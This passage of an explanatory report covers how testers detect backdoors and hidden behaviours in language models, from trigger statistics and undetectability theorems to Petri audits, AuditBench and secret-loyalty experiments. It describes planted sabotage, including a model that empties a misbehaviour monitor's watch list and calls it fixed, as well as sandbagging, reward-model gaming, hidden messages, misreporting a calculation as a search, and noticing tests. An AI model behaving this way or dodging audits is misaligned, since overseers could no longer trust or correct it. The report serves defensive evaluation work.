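The million tests in the third row would be a large programme by current standards, but would still miss the backdoor nine times out of ten. In the last row, q is exactly zero. This would happen if the trigger were the name of a firm's internal tool and the tester used a general-purpose set of prompts.

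An attacker can also pick a trigger phrase that nobody will guess. Language models typically have a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, so there are about 100,000^6, or 10^30, possible six-token phrases. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 30 trillion years. Most of these phrases are gibberish, which a careful attacker might avoid because it looks suspicious in training data. But choosing each token from only 2,000 common ones would still allow 6.4 × 10^19 phrases.

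Some triggers are much easier to hit by accident. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever a prompt contains three particular technical terms, which the attacker chose from a list of 10,000. There are about 167 billion possible combinations, but a long prompt with 300 different terms from the list contains about 4.5 million of them. If the terms are chosen at random, about 112,000 such prompts would give a 95 percent chance of including the right combination. This assumes that the tester knows the list and that the extra terms don't stop the backdoor from firing. Test design can matter more than the number of tests, since making a prompt longer takes little extra effort and raises the chance that it contains the trigger.

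Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proved a limit on what testers can learn from a model's inputs and outputs alone. The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when a prompt contains a trigger. Let ε be the share of test prompts with the trigger, δ the share of prompts with the trigger in real use, m the number of tests, and L the extra harm the second model does when triggered, on a scale from 0 to 1. If m × ε is at most 1/6, no method of estimating the risk in real use can guarantee an average error below 5δL/24 for both models. For a firm whose own name is the trigger, δ and L could both be close to 1, which would make this limit about 0.2, or a fifth of the scale. Srivastava compares this to testing a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and then selling it to someone who lives in the snow.

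Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, choosing each prompt in light of the previous answers doesn't improve a tester's chance of finding a backdoor. If the triggers are scattered unpredictably among all possible prompts, m tests find one with probability at most m × ε, however the tester chooses them. This result holds only if the model's other outputs give no hint of the backdoor, and real attackers may not achieve that.

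In practice, the tester doesn't know q, so they can't turn the number of tests they ran into a level of confidence without assuming something about the trigger. A buyer can learn more from a list of the dates, languages, organisations, tools and document types that the tests covered than from a statement that the model passed a million tests.

### Running the same tests again

If a hidden behaviour depends only on the prompt and the model's weights haven't changed, rerunning the same prompts doesn't lower the upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. A tester who runs the same 10,000 prompts every week will have made 520,000 runs after a year, but every run after the first week repeats a result the tester already has. If none shows anything, the rule of three gives a limit of about 3/10,000, or one in 3,300, rather than the one in 173,000 obtained by counting every run.

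If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor always fires when triggered, testing 520,000 independent prompts gives a chance of over 99 percent of finding it. Running the same 10,000 prompts every week for 52 weeks gives a chance of about 10 percent, the same as after the first week.

Repetition does help when the behaviour is partly random. Language models usually choose each token by a weighted draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a tester runs each of n prompts k times, the formula becomes

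P(detect) = 1 − (1 − q·[1 − (1 − f·g)^k])^n

A backdoor that fires only 5 percent of the time when its trigger is present has a 93 percent chance of firing at least once in 52 runs of a prompt that contains the trigger. As k grows, the expression in square brackets approaches 1 and the chance of detection approaches 1 − (1 − q)^n, a limit that only more varied prompts can raise.

Drawing many answers to the same prompt can expose much ordinary bad behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and with 74 percent at least once when they drew 10,000 answers to each request. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3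 to 18 percent. These were lapses in safety training, not planted backdoors, but they show that one answer per prompt reveals little about a model whose answers vary randomly.

Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely and sampled from the altered model. For each harmful answer, they then divided its probability under the original model by its probability under the altered one. The average of these ratios, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would do harm. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could measure a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the tester must already know what kind of harm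 to steer towards. It also works one prompt at a time, so it doesn't help if the tested prompts don't contain the trigger.

New prompts provide more information than repeated ones, even when they seem to ask the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19 percent. A team that replaced its 10,000 prompts every week would have tested 520,000 different prompts after a year, and could then fairly claim the limit of one in 173,000 for prompts of that kind.

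When the developer releases a new version of the model, the count of clean runs starts again, because the earlier runs were evidence about different weights. The old prompts become useful again, since nobody has seen how the new weights respond to them. A fixed weekly test is also a reasonable way for the customer of a hosted model to notice that the provider has changed something. For an open-weight model whose checksum is unchanged, the weekly test mainly checks whether the surrounding software still works. An exception is a test whose harness inserts the current date into every prompt, since each week's prompts are then slightly new and could set off a date trigger.

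### Replaying real traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) described a way to test a new model on real conversations before release. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a new one. Automated graders then look for misbehaviour. The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

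For behaviours whose frequency later changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical rate forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and underestimating is the dangerous direction. Williams and colleagues predicted that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but presents this to the user as a search, would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 answers. It occurred 35 times. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says that a replay would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replayed tools and the real ones, which better engineering might reduce.

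The method is useful to a tester looking for a backdoor because q is the actual share of recent conversations that contain the trigger, rather than a guess about what users might type. But that share may be tiny, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI adds that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of a million, which agrees with the 10 percent in the table.

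Williams and colleagues also excluded from the sample much of the traffic that matters most for data theft: business accounts, API calls, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A trigger that depends on a company's documents would have had a q of zero. OpenAI separately replayed 120,000 agent sessions by its employees, using another language model to imitate the tools, so the approach can extend to agents. The owner of an open-weight model could do something similar with its own logs, which are the best available sample of the prompts it cares about.

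Outside testers rarely have such logs, but they can use public collections of conversations. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, one such collection. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent traffic.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, an Anthropic study, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what would happen at the larger scale from tests in which nothing had gone wrong.

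An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model shows the behaviour when given that prompt. Two prompts may both produce harmless answers in a test even though one is a thousand times more likely to produce a harmful one. In large-scale use, most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers try to predict how high those probabilities will go when there are many more prompts.

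The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, note the share S of all test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts have higher scores.
4. For a release with n prompts, set S = 1/n and solve for the score of the worst prompt to expect: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back into a probability.

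The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The line means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a p of one in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more falls of a quarter give a p of about one in 180 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 49 for the worst of 100,000.

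Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the actual results. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

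They also tried the forecasting method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being switched off, or copy its weights or important information elsewhere. The forecasts were again better than the simpler model's. Copying weights or information elsewhere is fairly close to data exfiltration, but a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a network connection.

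Jones and colleagues state that they assume test prompts and prompts in real use come from the same distribution, which is the main limitation for hidden behaviour. They studied the effect of using more prompts, but not different kinds of prompts. Their largest forecasts also covered only about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much.

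Drawing a line through the ten highest scores assumes that risk rises gradually from the safest prompts to the most dangerous ones, and a backdoor is likely to violate this assumption. With a well-made backdoor, p is practically zero on every prompt without the trigger and close to 1 on every prompt with it. If none of the 1,000 test prompts contains the trigger, the ten highest scores reflect the model's ordinary weaknesses, and a line through them can't predict the jump. The method is therefore better suited to misbehaviour that nobody planted, or to a sloppy backdoor that sometimes activates on prompts that merely resemble the trigger.

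### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that ingenuity and full access to a model's weights are not always enough to expose a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get whichever decision they want by changing a few details of an application so slightly that nobody would notice.

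Their theorem for black-box testing applies to any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. If they do, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that no tester without the key can find, in a feasible amount of computing time, even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This makes q, as defined above, effectively zero for every practical way of choosing prompts.

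The theorem for white-box testing is stronger but covers only two simple types of model, those built on random features of the data and neural networks with a single hidden layer. Even with the complete weights and the training data, a tester can't detect a backdoor in these models noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, as cryptographers and computer scientists believe.

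Neither theorem shows that any released language model contains such a backdoor, or how likely one is. The white-box theorem also doesn't cover the large, many-layered networks used in today's language models. Later theorists extended the idea to some language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the cryptographic tools they needed as "far from practical". In that extension, even the models without a backdoor had to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary models don't. Examining the weights of a current open-weight model may therefore still reveal a backdoor. The black-box theorem is more worrying for customers of a hosted model, who can't see what software the provider runs.

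The theorems also assume the attacker controls more than some of the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only labels poisoned examples can't get the same protection. The attacker's training procedure has to teach the model to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

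This is more useful after an incident than before one. Kaneko's defender starts with examples of the trigger, which a tester who has seen only clean results doesn't have, and the proof concerns working out the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. But a company that has caught a model misbehaving several times might be able to work out what triggered it, and then block new variants of the trigger as well as the ones it has seen.

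It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few secret inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y, a user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and have the program add the two results. Each question now looks random, so it is unlikely to hit a secret input, and the user can repeat the process and take the majority answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that related methods work when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. Nobody has shown how to do this for writing a report or running a command, where a request can't be split into random pieces and the answer reassembled in the same way.

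## Searching for hidden behaviour by prompting the model

In an audit, the tester chooses each prompt based on what the model has done so far, rather than working through a fixed set of questions. Srivastava proved that adapting the prompts can't help against a backdoor that leaves no hints. But many hidden behaviours do leave hints, such as an odd refusal or an unusual focus on where the user works, and following them up can lead a tester to a trigger they would never have guessed. An audit in which the tester can only send prompts and read the output is called a black-box audit, and it is the only kind open to customers of a hosted model.

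### The steps of an audit

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to summarise patient records, and its head of security worries that the agent might leak them. A tester first writes down what the agent might do and under what conditions. "It leaks data" is too vague to test, so the tester might instead write "it puts a patient's details into a web search when the patient is a diplomat". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the company's researchers spend most of their test-writing time on this stage. They collect ideas from real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues, and don't immediately discard implausible ones.

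The tester then turns each suspicion into several scenarios. Each scenario needs a user, standing instructions for the model, documents to read and tools to use. The hospital scenario might include a fake records system, search engine and email account. The tester varies whatever could be part of a trigger, including names, dates, languages and diagnoses. Anthropic suggests trying drafts on a few models first, including older ones that misbehave more readily. If none of them misbehaves, the scenario may not offer a real opportunity to do so.

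Next the tester runs the scenarios as long conversations, since some behaviours appear only after several turns. The model also needs tools. For example, the tester can't observe whether a model would send data if it has no way to send any. It often helps to return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently, to see whether a small change produces new behaviour.

Prompting a model repeatedly soon produces more text than testers can read, so they have another language model, the judge, score every transcript for signs of malicious behaviour. They then read the highest-scoring transcripts themselves.

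When a transcript looks odd, the tester tries to find the cause by changing one detail at a time. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a behaviour that resembles data exfiltration but that nobody had planted. Models from several companies, working as agents inside fictional firms, found evidence of wrongdoing during routine tasks and tried to disclose it without being asked. They did so less often when their instructions gave them less independence, or when the firm's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some models even reported plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

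Finally, the tester checks the explanation on prompts that were not used to form it. Half should contain the suspected trigger, and the other half should be identical except for the trigger. If the hospital's agent leaks data when handling 45 of 50 records about diplomats and none of 50 matching records about teachers, coincidence is implausible. It also helps to run the same prompts on a model that is known to be clean, because ordinary models also behave strangely.

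### Petri and other investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model that carries out most of these steps by itself. The best-known example is Petri, which Anthropic released publicly in October 2025. The tester writes a "seed instruction", usually a paragraph describing a situation to explore. A model called the auditor then invents the user, writes the target model's standing instructions, makes up tools and supplies their results. If the target refuses something, the auditor can go back a few turns and try another approach. Because the tools are imaginary, the target can't actually send data anywhere through them.

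According to Petri's current manual, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, each conversation can last up to 30 turns. The judge then scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. Running all 170 or more seed instructions that come with Petri typically takes a few hours.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

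A buyer who hears that a model "passed Petri" needs to know which seed instructions the tester used. The standard ones test for general faults such as deception, flattery and power-seeking. To find out what a model does with a particular hospital's records, the tester has to write seeds about that hospital. The scores also depend on how many of the scenarios tempt the model to misbehave, so they are useful mainly for comparing models on the same scenarios.

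Even a well-written scenario can fail as a test if the model doesn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. In January 2026 Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, partly because models had begun to recognise that they were being tested. The opportunities to misbehave now came later in the conversation, surrounded by mundane material, and some models missed them. The lack of misbehaviour in their transcripts could therefore reflect inattention as much as good behaviour.

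### Auditing games

To test whether audits work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and another team, which doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is, tries to identify it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential game of this kind run at Anthropic. The model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, even where those scores didn't match users' preferences. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it predicted that graders would score them higher. Four teams investigated. The three with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the goal, using a mixture of searches through the training data, analysis of the model's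 internal activity, and unusual prompts. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed to find the goal.

One team's failure is only limited evidence against black-box audits, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, adds to it. People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic replaced the human teams with an investigator agent that could start afresh each time. The agent solved the game in 13 percent of attempts and tended to stick with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and used another process to combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The most important tools were a search of the training data and an analysis of the model's internal activity, neither of which a black-box tester has. These figures may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had developed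 it on the same game.

An audit can do much better when the model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to conceal it, and mixed them with two clean versions. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashing program that watched for AI misbehaviour, it emptied the program's list of things to watch for and reported the problem fixed. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and correctly told the three saboteurs from the two clean models.

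Petri's automatic report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but the report averaged scores over thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults, so those transcripts didn't stand out. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one by one. A buyer who receives only average scores from an audit therefore misses the most useful part, the individual transcripts. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than Treutlein and colleagues had intended, because they sometimes sabotaged programming work that had nothing to do with Anthropic.

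The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a much harder game, in which auditors looked for sandbagging models, which deliberately do worse on tests than they could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models, mainly by prompting them and reading transcripts, with some analysis of internal activity. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly judged all three clean models to be sandbagging.

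The false accusations happened because the opposing team had given the clean models harmless quirks, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language. Real models also have many quirks, though nobody added them to confuse auditors. An auditor who treats every quirk as a sign of hidden behaviour will accuse most of the models they examine, and buyers will learn to ignore the auditor.

### AuditBench

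Each of these games involved only a few models, so it was hard to tell which methods worked in general. To test methods more broadly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models by training copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. Some behaviours appear in almost every conversation, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment. Others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third hides messages in its output when its task appears to be writing training data for other models. None of the 14 behaviours involves stealing data, but the models that respond to a particular kind of user or task are reasonable stand-ins for models with a backdoor.

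The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 demonstrations, conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. They trained others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in response to suitable prompts, the models taught by demonstrations at first admitted their behaviour about 9 percent of the time and those taught by documents about 51 percent. They then trained every model against confessing, in a weaker and a stronger version. After the stronger training, the rates were about 1 and 2 percent respectively. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two levels of training against confession.

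An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, examined each target model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could write about 25,000 tokens per investigation and then had to list ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

Apart from ordinary chat, the agent could use three prompting techniques. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation around it. In some set-ups the agent had to write all these prompts itself, while in others a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the results.

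| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of the three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard Petri run | 30.9% |

The techniques were useful to the agent only when a helper supplied the prompts. Without the helper, the agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it, and it often used prefilling to start the model's response with words the model would probably have written anyway. Much of the benefit came from trying many different prompts, consistent with the earlier point that variety matters more than the number of runs. The remaining five set-ups let the agent read or alter the model's internal activity. They helped with some models,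 but none did as well overall as the best prompting techniques.

User sampling was particularly good at exposing the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. The agent rarely noticed this behaviour in ordinary chat, because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. When the model itself wrote the user's messages, it produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because it had seen many of them in training. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies and found the favouritism. With a helper model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the version taught by documents and 14 of 16 on the version taught by demonstrations. Both versions had only the weaker training against confession. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for finding backdoors, because the model produced its own trigger.

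The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the sets of tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2 percent for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. For these harder models, no tool raised the success rate more than about 2 percentage points above that of ordinary chat, and most tools lowered it.

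The likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour can reproduce parts of them, especially when it continues raw text, which resembles the form in which it learned them. With a helper, text completion exposed more than 80 percent of the behaviours taught by documents. A model trained only on demonstrations learns how to act in a situation without seeing a description of that behaviour. An attacker would most naturally teach a backdoor by example, so the lower figures are more relevant to a buyer worried about backdoors.

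Even the lower figures may be optimistic, because the agent knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues included no clean models among the 56, so their success rates don't show how often the same agent would wrongly report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might use the same tools better.

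### Searching for a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger included clean models and gave their auditors different amounts of information. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged the user in about 70 percent of test conversations where the user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. They did so in at most one conversation in 40 when the user's views were not extreme, and at most one in 100 when the user supported a different politician.

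The auditors used five prompting techniques: asking the model directly, prefilling its answer, prefilling what looked like its private notes, having it continue raw text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 outputs from each model for each technique. They repeated this at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing everything about the loyalty.

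Without the politician's name, the auditors' detection rate was zero for every technique and every model, even when they knew what kind of user would set off the behaviour. By the rule of three, zero detections in the 30 outputs from each technique on each model is compatible with a true rate of up to 10 percent. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 outputs per model, which lowers that limit to 2 percent.

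Once the auditors knew the name, the techniques succeeded in 0 to 17 percent of outputs, and asking directly worked best. The average across the five techniques was 3 to 6 percent, depending on the model.

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri 20 times on each model at each level. Its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the clean ones until the auditor was given both the politician and the kind of user. With that information, the loyal models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. However, the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, because it complied with many extreme requests, regardless of whom they were meant to help. An auditor who tested only the loyal version would have correctly identified it as loyal, but from nearly worthless evidence.

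The automatic judge for the five prompting techniques also produced false positives. It flagged 106 outputs as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers confirmed 71 of them by hand. In some of the others, a model had invented a vague hidden loyalty because the prompt suggested one. After this check, the clean models had no detections under any of the five techniques.

To distinguish real loyalty from general compliance, the researchers repeated the prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model with other politicians' names. They detected loyalty to the right politician in 18 percent of outputs and to each of four others in 4 to 8 percent. In principle, an auditor who doesn't know the name could try every plausible one. But testing 200 names in 50 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations, or more than a thousand full runs of Petri, so an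 auditor would have to start with the names that seem most likely.

The researchers had more success searching the training data, which a black-box auditor doesn't have. They asked a language model to rate how concerning 100 random training examples were. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven that received the worst rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, only three received that rating, including one poisoned example.

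These models were small, and they acted on their loyalty less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. Some audits may therefore have failed because the model didn't act on its loyalty, rather than because it hid the loyalty well. A real attacker might accept an unreliable backdoor if it was harder to find.

### Choices for the tester

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between trying many suspicions briefly and examining a few closely. Petri is built for the first, and a companion tool called Bloom writes a set of tests for a single behaviour. Beginning broadly makes sense, but a broad search can mislead whoever does the follow-up. In AuditBench, the results of a standard Petri run helped the agent recognise a model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but reduced its success with a model that withholds information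 to protect animals from 60 to 37 of 64. Agents that read the Petri results asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Anthropic's jump from 13 to 42 percent suggests that several investigators who work separately and compare notes at the end are less likely to make the same mistake.

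A specific suspicion also helps, as the secret-loyalty study shows. A ministry that suspects a model of favouring a certain government should name that government in its tests instead of asking about hidden loyalties in general. But a leading question can produce the answer it suggests, so the ministry should also ask the same questions about several other governments and test another model for comparison. Buyers often have a better idea of what to suspect than professional testers, because they know who would want their data.

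Testers may as well ask a model outright whether it has a hidden behaviour, since asking takes almost no effort, but the answer is unreliable. In the game that Marks and colleagues ran, direct questions never revealed the hidden goal, and the AuditBench models rarely confessed after training. When the AuditBench researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A confession is worth following up if it names something testable, like a particular trigger or address. A denial is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because the model might simply never have learned to describe it.

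Deciding when to stop is harder. Researchers usually stop when time runs out, after anything from two hours to 160, so a failed search reflects the time limit as much as the model. It is better to decide in advance which kinds of scenario the audit must cover, and to continue until the testers have confirmed or explained every serious oddity. Testers can also ask a colleague to secretly include a model known to have a hidden behaviour similar to the one they fear. If they miss it, their methods are too weak, and spending more hours on the same methods won't help much.

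The success rates give a rough idea of how reassuring a failed search should be. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour. After a failed search with a method that would find the behaviour 22 percent of the time, that chance falls only to about 0.8 percent. With a method that would find it 58 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. These figures assume that the behaviour the buyer fears is about as hard to find as the ones planted in the experiments.

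### Are planted behaviours realistic?

That assumption is open to doubt, because researchers created nearly all of the hidden behaviours in these studies themselves, usually with brief extra training at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a model in a small, recognisable way, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. The training can also have side effects. An error in their data taught many of their models to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply. They found this in about 20 percent of the transcripts they checked, and had to retrain the affected models and repeat the experiments.

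Planted behaviours could also be unusually hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. A model that arrived at the same strategy by reasoning might write the plan down where a tester could read it. But it might also adapt to the tester's methods, which their models couldn't do.

Researchers are unlikely to settle this disagreement soon for behaviours that nobody intended, because they can measure a method's success rate only when they already know what a model is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend trying every method on models trained in many different ways. The disagreement matters less for backdoors, because an attacker would also have to plant one and could use much the same training as the researchers did. But an attacker with more time and money might hide the backdoor better, so a buyer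 has little reason to trust a method on an attacker's model if it fails on the researchers' models.

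## Comparing a model's work for different users

A ministry that suspects a model of favouring a certain government can test for this without finding a trigger phrase. In a paired test, it gives the model the same job many times, changes only who the work is for, and checks whether the quality changes too. For example, it might ask for the same login page on behalf of an American hospital and a Chinese one, then try to break into both. In AuditBench, the investigator agent used a similar comparison, between users from different companies, to catch the model that favours Anthropic's researchers.

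A paired test would probably miss a backdoor triggered by one exact phrase. But a model that treats people differently because of who they are should do so however the prompt describes them, so the exact wording matters less. The tester still has to guess which difference between users triggers the behaviour. For example, repeated comparisons between American and Chinese users would not expose a model that sabotages shipping companies.

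The prompts must be identical except for the customer's identity. If the American prompt is longer, or mentions security, the code may differ for that reason alone. The test also needs a harmless named customer, such as a football club, because naming anyone can change a model's work. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* describes an experiment in which models reviewed identical code labelled as the work of different authors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whichever author the label named, though least so for OpenAI's own models. A tester who had only compared one rival's label with no label would have mistaken this general caution for prejudice against that rival.

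The scoring method also matters. Testers can attack the finished program, run a scanner over its code, or ask another language model to grade it. A grading model should not see the customer's name, because it may also be biased. Scanners can miss nearly all vulnerable programs. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, reports that Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models, ran a scanner with a set of Meta's rules over 1,840 apps. The scanner flagged two, while attacks succeeded against 1,144.

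### How many programs to compare

One attempted upload is enough to prove that a model can send data out. Every coding model, however, writes some flawed programs for every kind of customer, so finding one proves very little. The tester has to examine many programs to show that the rate of flawed ones is higher for one customer than for another.

In October 2026, Hirundo reported that attackers could break into 70 percent of the apps that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese one. Suppose these are the model's true rates, p₁ and p₂. The number of apps needed for each customer is roughly

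n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (80 percent power). The formula gives 7.84 × 0.4519 / 0.0121, or about 290 apps per customer. If the true gap were half as large, with rates of 64.5 and 59 percent, the tester would need about 1,200 per customer.

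Testers usually compare many customers at once, which increases the risk of a false alarm. With 27 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, a model that treats everyone alike would show at least one "significant" difference about three times in four. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by 27. This raises z₁ to about 3.11 and the number of apps to about 580 per customer, ideally spread over many tasks.

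### Three tests of Chinese coding models

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike, a security software company, ran the open weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, including named American companies and "a financial institution based in Tibet". They sent the model every combination five times, for 250 programs per description. Another language model graded the programs from 1 to 5. On 85 programs that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

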